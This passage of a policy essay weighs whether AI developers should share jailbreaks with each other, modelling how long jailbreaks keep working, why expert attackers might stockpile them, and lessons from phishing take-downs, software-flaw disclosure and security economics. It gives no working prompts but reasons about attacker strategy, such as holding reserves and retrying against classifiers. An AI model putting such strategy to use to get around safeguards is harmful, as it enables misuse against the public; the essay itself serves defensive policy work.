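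If the doubling time has halved, to 2.15 months, attackers gain much more by waiting. They would maximize the expected value of a jailbreak with a 12-month half-life by holding it for 15.2 months, which gives 3.35, compared with 1.90 at the longer doubling time. A jailbreak with a 6-month half-life now has an expected value of 1.90. To remove the gain from waiting, developers would have to cut the half-life to about 1.5 months, instead of 3. If progress is only 1.4 times as fast, rather than twice, they would have to cut it to about 2.1 months.

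Faster progress may also shorten half-lives, because developers release new models more often and an old jailbreak may not work on the next one. That is far from certain, since the public jailbreak for one DeepSeek model still worked on its successor. According to the essay, some new models are still vulnerable to very common jailbreaks. If a developer doesn't patch public jailbreaks, an attacker can save a jailbreak for later with little risk that it will stop working.

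### Who could be holding jailbreaks back

People who copy public prompts have no private jailbreaks to hold back. When a prompt stops working, they wait for someone to post another, so sharing helps by shortening the time each prompt works. Persistent offenders can buy a replacement cheaply or assemble one with little effort if the model is weakly defended, but on a well-defended model they may also have to wait. Most of them want money or messages now, so they gain little from keeping jailbreaks in reserve.

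Expert teams are the ones with a reason to hold jailbreaks back. The July essay calls it reasonably likely that some well-funded groups are already stockpiling them, but offers no direct evidence. It also suggests that groups with the necessary skills may not have started looking for them, because models aren't yet useful enough to those groups. Google saw state-linked groups use simple methods on Gemini, but that doesn't show whether they have better ones in reserve.

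The group in Ablon's study kept software flaws secret for years, and Ablon advises people who attack for a living to keep a few for each piece of software. A similar reserve of several jailbreaks makes shorter half-lives less of a problem for its owner. If a team holds five jailbreaks that fail independently, the chance that at least one still works after 13 months is 96% with a half-life of 12 months, 72% with a half-life of 6 months, and 22% with a half-life of 3 months.

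Those figures overstate how safe an attacker's reserve is if all five jailbreaks rely on the same technique, because one good patch could block all five. This is another reason for developers to share techniques and test patches on many variants. If they shared only individual prompts, most of the reserve would still work.

When attackers hold jailbreaks back, the effect of sharing is also hard to judge from reported attacks. Axelrod and Iliev warn about software that a defender who sees only minor attacks may be facing an opponent who is waiting until the stakes justify a major one. If few attacks are reported in the year after a sharing agreement, attackers could have run out of jailbreaks or could be saving them. A sudden rise in attacks could mean that they no longer expect their jailbreaks to last.

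## What happened when rivals shared threat data in other fields

AI developers have published no figures that show whether sharing jailbreaks reduces misuse. Computer security companies have faced the same choice for decades, and in a few cases researchers measured what happened when competitors shared or withheld information about attackers. The best data are on phishing sites, the fake bank websites that criminals use to collect customers' passwords.

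### Phishing sites that the wrong company knew about

Banks hire take-down companies to find copies of their websites and get the hosts to remove them. While looking for copies of its own clients' sites, a take-down company also finds copies of sites belonging to its competitors' clients. It has no contract to remove those, so they may stay up unless it passes the addresses on.

For *The Consequence of Non-Cooperation in the Fight Against Phishing*, Moore and Clayton (2008) obtained six months of address lists from two large take-down companies that did not share their lists. They combined these with other lists and checked how long each site survived. *Cooperative attack and defense in distributed networks* (Moore, 2008) gives detailed figures for the last three months of 2007.

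| Who knew about the site | Company A: sites | Company A: average hours online | Company B: sites | Company B: average hours online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the company hired to remove it | 2,267 | 13 | 1,540 | 16 |
| The hired company first, then others | 395 | 39 | 443 | 26 |
| Others first, then the hired company | 2,225 | 51 | 80 | 31 |
| Only others | 2,219 | 112 | 115 | 43 |

Company A never learned of 31% of the sites imitating its clients, and those sites lasted on average more than four days longer than the sites only company A knew about. At least 1,424 sites imitated one of its client banks during the three months, and company A knew of 760 of them.

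The averages don't show how much longer the worst sites lasted than typical ones. Half of the sites that company A missed were gone within about 20 hours, because banks, volunteers or the owners of the hijacked computers also got sites removed. But 12.5% of the missed sites lasted more than a week, compared with 3.2% of the sites it knew about.

The 13-hour figure makes company A look a little too fast, because a site that disappears within hours gives nobody else time to find it. Counting every site that company A found first, whether or not others found it later, raises the average to about 17 hours. The same bias should have made the sites company A missed look short-lived, because it had more time to find the ones that survived. The missed sites still lasted longest, which is good evidence that not knowing about a site delayed its removal. However, some of them may have been harder to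 remove, in which case telling company A about them would have helped less than the figures suggest.

To estimate the cost of the delay, Moore assumed that each site caught 8.5 victims before anyone detected it and another 8.5 for every day it stayed up, at $572 per victim. By this estimate, phishing put $117 million at risk for company A's clients in three months, $62 million of it because of the lack of sharing. *Non-cooperation in the fight against phishing*, Clayton's post on the Light Blue Touchpaper blog, gives $326 million a year for the two companies' clients combined. These are rough estimates, but people did keep falling for old sites. Threatpost reported in 2009 that spammers were still advertising about 60% of the phishing sites that had survived for a month.

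Company B's clients would have gained much less from sharing. Phishing put $20 million at risk for them, and only about $0.8 million of that was due to not sharing. Company B had a more complete list, but its clients were also easier to protect. Most were small banks and credit unions that criminals seldom imitated, and companies missed a larger share of the sites imitating banks that were attacked more often. An exchange between the two companies would therefore have been lopsided, as it would probably be between Anthropic and a developer with weaker safeguards.

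These results support the second premise of the case for sharing, that recipients can act on a warning well and soon enough. They also show that a company may know about an attack and do nothing. One gang, which was behind about half of all phishing, used each web domain it registered to imitate up to 25 banks, so getting a domain suspended protected all of those banks. Companies A and B tracked the gang's domains constantly but tried to remove them only when the gang was targeting one of their paying clients. Domains launched on days when neither company had a client under attack lasted 141 hours on average, compared with 41 to 48 hours on other days.

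A jailbreak report could also go unaddressed if the developer that receives it has no reason to spend money on a patch. Take-down companies at least had clients who paid them for each removal or would notice if they failed, but few of an AI developer's customers would notice an unpatched jailbreak.

### Why the take-down companies refused

Moore and Clayton recommended that take-down companies start exchanging their raw lists immediately. The companies agreed that sharing would speed up removals, according to Light Blue Touchpaper (2008), but did not want to share their lists without being paid. A long list was one of the things they advertised to banks. They also feared that competitors would use the lists to poach clients, and sharing would have made it easier for new companies to enter the market.

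Eric Olson, a vice president at the take-down company Cyveillance, objected most forcefully. Finding phishing sites takes technology, staff and a lot of money. If the best companies had to give their results to weaker competitors, Olson argued, they would move their people to other products and leave banks with the least competent providers.

Moore and Clayton accepted that free riding was a concern but thought Olson exaggerated it. Each company would still need to look for sites imitating its own clients, and passing on the others it found would take little extra effort. They also pointed out that unpaid volunteers were already finding many sites. The banks could have made the companies share by refusing to hire any that didn't, because there were few banks and they were the ones paying. Moore later told Harvard Magazine about trying and failing to persuade the companies to share.

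Antivirus companies also once competed on who had the longest list of viruses, and magazines tested how many each product caught. Moore explains that the results depended heavily on who had supplied the test viruses, which led companies to start sharing samples. They have done so since the early 1990s and now compete on price and service instead. When one newcomer was slow to hand over a mobile phone virus, the rest of the industry was outraged. But the companies share only within a closed group whose members have shown they have something to contribute.

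So the same kind of company shared threat data in one industry and refused to in another. The difference seems to be whether customers chose suppliers for their private threat collections. In this respect AI developers look more like today's antivirus makers, since hardly anyone picks a chatbot because its developer has a large collection of jailbreaks. Olson's objection is therefore weaker for AI developers, though it would become stronger if they began to win contracts by claiming that their models resist jailbreaks that work on competitors' models.

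Companies can also pay each other for data. In *The Phish Market Protocol*, Moran and Moore designed an exchange in which the seller of a phishing site's address first sends only the name of the bank the site imitates. The buyer decides whether it wants the address. Either way, it returns an encrypted token worth 1 if it wanted the address and did not already have it, and 0 otherwise. The seller cannot read individual tokens, so it does not learn who the buyer's clients are. It can add the tokens together, and at the end of an agreed period the buyer reveals the total and pays for that number of addresses. In a test on two weeks of real lists from two take-down companies in April 2009, the procedure delayed each address by about five seconds.

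A similar arrangement could compensate a well-defended AI developer that gives more than it receives. Recipients would pay only for jailbreaks that worked on their own models and that they had not already patched. But deciding whether a jailbreak is new or just a reworded version of an old one takes judgement, whereas a web address can easily be checked against a list. A seller could submit the same technique many times in different words.

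### How far the phishing results apply to jailbreaks

Once a host removes a phishing site, nobody can visit it at that address again, whereas a patched jailbreak may still work when reworded. The gain from sharing a phishing address is therefore roughly the upper limit of the gain from sharing a single prompt. Antivirus samples are a better comparison because each company studies a shared sample and writes its own detection rule, much as a developer would retrain its own classifier on a shared technique.

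Online platforms exchange fingerprints of known terrorist and child abuse images so that each can block new uploads. Software computes the fingerprint from the picture itself, and a good one stays nearly the same after someone resizes or compresses the file. People can still get past it by altering an image heavily, but the image has to remain recognisable to be worth posting, whereas an attacker can change every word of a jailbreak prompt as long as it still works. Like jailbreakers, uploaders can also go to a smaller platform that doesn't check fingerprints, so a match on one platform doesn't mean the image is gone from the internet.

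The phishing studies provide little evidence on whether attackers move elsewhere or find replacements, the third and fourth premises. Moore and Clayton measured how long sites lasted and estimated the number of victims from that. If criminals responded to faster removal by building more sites, the true reduction in victims would be smaller. The gang that imitated 25 banks at a time adapted to removals by changing how it hosted its sites.

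Sharing jailbreaks is also riskier than sharing phishing addresses, because a leaked list of jailbreaks would teach criminals something new. They learn almost nothing from a leaked list of phishing addresses, because they built the sites. Evidence on the danger of leaks has to come instead from software flaws, which attackers can also exploit once they hear of them.

### Software flaws: sooner patches, sooner attacks

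Disclosing a software flaw can put pressure on its maker to fix it. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) studied this effect in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*. In a 2005 version of the work, they used records from CERT/CC, the coordination centre, and a database run by the company SecurityFocus. Early disclosure led software makers to release patches sooner, and they were quicker to patch flaws that CERT/CC had disclosed than other flaws.

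CERT/CC warns the software maker privately and allows time for a fix before publishing anything. Moore credits the speed of these fixes to CERT/CC's working relationship with software makers, and contrasts CERT/CC with Bugtraq, a mailing list where researchers often published everything immediately. CERT/CC may also have handled more serious flaws, which makers would have hurried to fix anyway. Still, the comparison is encouraging for the proposed jailbreak clearinghouse because it suggests that private warnings with a deadline can get flaws fixed at least as fast as public embarrassment does.

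A maker told privately about a flaw has a reason to patch it quickly if it expects the flaw to become public after a deadline. Members of the Frontier Model Forum receive jailbreaks with no prospect of publication, so the finding does not show that they will patch quickly.

*Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006) used honeypots to study how disclosing security flaws affects attacks. Honeypots are computers that researchers connect to the internet only to be attacked. Because a honeypot has no legitimate users, attacks on it are easy to recognise, and it records attacks that an ordinary victim would never notice or report. The researchers matched the traffic reaching 14 honeypots with 328 randomly chosen flaws, over nine periods of about a week each between November 2002 and December 2003. Some flaws were still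 secret, some were public without a patch, and others had patches. Several changed status during the study.

The researchers compared flaws that became public with flaws that stayed secret over the same weeks. Publishing a flaw added about 0.74 attacks per computer per day, and releasing a patch for an already public flaw removed about 0.48. Releasing a patch for a secret flaw, which also makes the flaw public, appeared to add 0.25, but that estimate is too uncertain to rule out no effect.

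Using a different statistical method that also accounted for each honeypot's location, the researchers estimated that publication added only 0.11 attacks a day. They also found that patched flaws drew slightly more attacks than public flaws without patches. When they then accounted for how long ago each flaw had become public or received a patch, they again found that patching a known flaw reduced attacks. Only 44 of the 328 flaws attracted any attacks, so it isn't surprising that the estimated effect of patching changes with the method. With every method, they found that publication increases attacks.

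Patches helped attackers. The first attack came an average of 40 days after a flaw was published without a patch, but only 16 days after when the patch was released with the announcement. An attacker can work out the flaw from what the patch changes, then attack anyone who has not installed the patch.

Hosted AI models largely avoid this problem, because there is no patch for users to install or attackers to study. But a leaked jailbreak can be used the same day, whereas attackers usually needed weeks to turn news of a software flaw into a working attack. Anthropic expects to fix many jailbreaks in 1 to 10 days, which would have been fast enough to stop most attackers in 2003 but would be too slow for a leaked prompt.

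A later comparison, *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, found that full public disclosure made attacks start earlier, spread faster and reach more potential targets than limited disclosure. The total number of attacks did not change. The effect was larger when many other flaws were becoming public, perhaps because attackers knew defenders were busy. If jailbreaks behave similarly, leaking a repository of several hundred jailbreaks would do more harm than leaking them one at a time.

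Both studies concern public disclosure, so they describe what happens if shared information leaks rather than when sharing works. They bear on the fifth premise, that sharing does not cause more harm than it prevents, and suggest that a leak would mainly make attacks happen sooner. Attackers who start sooner have more time before a patch arrives, so the same number of attempts could do more damage.

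Patches also work differently in the two fields. Suppose a fraction *n* of all computers has a flaw and a fraction *p* of those have the patch. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang reason that someone who launches *k* attacks at random can expect

successful attacks = k × n × (1 − p)

If every computer had a flaw and 95% have been patched, 20 attacks on randomly chosen computers produce one success on average. A classifier that blocks 95% of jailbreak attempts on a single model gives the same result. But the patched computers are safe however many attacks anyone launches, because the patch removed the flaw, while the classifier only lowers the probability that each attempt works. An attacker can keep trying on the same model, and if attempts are independent, 20 of them give a 64% chance of at least one success. Shared jailbreak patches therefore need to be combined with a way to notice and ban people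 who keep trying, which software patches don't require.

Restricting who receives a warning creates a different danger by leaving others exposed. Some companies buy information about newly discovered software flaws and share it with their subscribers and the software's maker at the same time. Moore cites work by Kannan and Telang showing that this arrangement is not optimal for society, because people who don't subscribe cannot protect themselves in time. Developers outside the Frontier Model Forum are in a similar position, although attackers have less reason to look for a jailbreak elsewhere when members fix it quietly than when they announce it publicly.

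### Sector information-sharing centres

In 1998 the US government began encouraging industries that run critical infrastructure, such as banking, power and telephone service, to set up information sharing and analysis centres. Members report attacks and weaknesses to their industry's centre, which passes on what the others need to know. Nineteen large technology companies announced a centre for their own industry in January 2001.

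According to Moore, the results were mixed. Some industries set up their centres quickly, and others took several years. Many companies worried about giving security information to competitors and the government, as AI developers do now. A channel can therefore exist without companies wanting to use it. We can't tell from this whether the companies that did use their centres suffered fewer successful attacks.

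*The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) describes two incidents involving alleged or actual leaks from CERT/CC. In January 2003, the security company Next Generation Software Services cut ties with the centre, alleging that it had told third parties, including potential competitors, about flaws the company had reported. In the other, a hacker intercepted CERT/CC's documents about a serious flaw in a Sun Microsystems product and posted the details on a public mailing list.

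Two incidents are not enough to calculate a leak rate without the total number of flaws the centre handled, which was large. They do show that an outsider can steal reports from a trusted central body, and that a contributor may leave if it merely suspects the body of favouring its rivals. It would be sensible to assume that a jailbreak clearinghouse will also leak at some point and to limit what it holds, for example by deleting working prompts once every affected developer has reproduced them.

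### When sharing makes companies spend less

Economists have studied whether companies that share security information end up better protected or merely spend less because others are spending. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) models two companies that would each lose a fixed amount if an attacker broke in. Each spends on security until another dollar would save it less than a dollar in expected losses. If they share information, part of what one company spends also protects the other.

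One proof shows that when companies share threat data, each spends less on security than it would alone. Security may rise, fall or stay the same, depending on how easily a company can replace its own work with the data it receives.

Suppose each company wants 100 units of security, whether from its own work or its rival's. A company that shares passes on half the value of its work to its rival.

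| What they do | Company 1 spends | Company 2 spends | Security of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither shares | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Both share | 67 | 67 | 100 |
| Only company 2 shares | 50 | 100 | 100 |

When both companies share, each saves a third of its budget, but neither is any safer. Gordon and colleagues count the saving as a gain for society, which is reasonable when the companies bear the losses themselves. But sharing jailbreaks is meant to reduce misuse, and in this example sharing would not reduce it.

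The last row shows that company 1 does best by taking its rival's information and sharing none of its own, which cuts its spending from 67 to 50. If company 2 reasons the same way, both are back to spending 100. Gordon and colleagues conclude that a sharing agreement needs incentives to hold it together, and that without them companies will spend too little on security.

Sharing improves security when the recipient could not easily have produced the information itself. If a developer learns of a technique its own testers would never have thought of, it has little reason to cut its testing, so the report adds to its protection. But if it receives hundreds of ordinary prompts that it could have generated, it may run fewer tests. It could even cut back so far that it ends up less secure than before, if the steady supply of reports makes its own testing seem pointless. This is another reason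 to share a few new techniques instead of large collections of routine ones.

The model leaves out two things that matter for AI. First, a developer bears only a small part of the harm when someone uses its AI system to defraud people or build a weapon, so it has reason to spend too little on safeguards even before rivals share anything with it. Second, the model assumes that each company's losses don't depend on what happens to the other. If an AI developer helps a competitor patch a jailbreak, some of the people blocked by the patch may switch to the developer's own system.

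Gal-Or and Ghose reach a more hopeful conclusion by looking at customers instead of costs. In their model, two competing companies first choose how much to spend on security and how much to share, and then set prices. Demand for company *i*'s product is

qᵢ = aᵢ − b₁pᵢ + b₂pⱼ + Bᵢ

where *aᵢ* is its starting level of demand, *pᵢ* is its own price and *pⱼ* is its rival's. The number *b₂* measures how readily customers switch between the two products. *Bᵢ* is the extra demand that comes from customers trusting the products more, after subtracting what the company loses if shared information leaks.

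When either of two competing companies improves its security or shares more, confidence in the whole industry can rise, so both sell more and have less need to cut prices. If one shares or invests more, the other gains by doing the same. The effect is strongest for large companies and in industries where the products are close substitutes. Companies also share more and spend more on security when they join an agreement one after another than when they decide at the same time, because the first member's commitment gives the next a reason to match it.

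The two models differ on whether sharing lowers spending because they assume different benefits. In Gordon and colleagues' model, a rival's work lets a company do less itself, while in Gal-Or and Ghose's, the company benefits because customers reward the whole industry for being secure. Even then, companies share less than would be best for society, and a government that wanted more sharing would have to offer incentives.

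Companies that take down phishing sites refused to share threat data with each other, even though they sold similar services to the same banks. Gal-Or and Ghose's optimistic model would predict that sharing is most valuable in such a market, but it doesn't account for companies whose private lists of threats are part of what they sell.

How sharing affects AI developers' own spending on security depends largely on whether their customers care about jailbreaks. A phishing attack takes money from a bank's own customers, but the victims of a jailbreak are usually not the developer's customers, most of whom notice safeguards only when a harmless request is blocked. Businesses that lost access to Fable 5 for almost three weeks have a reason to care, and so does any developer that fears stricter rules after a competitor's failure. Those pressures could lead developers to share more and also spend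 more on security. Where the pressures are weak, it is safer to expect a developer to treat its rivals' reports as a substitute for its own work, unless an agreement also requires it to keep testing.
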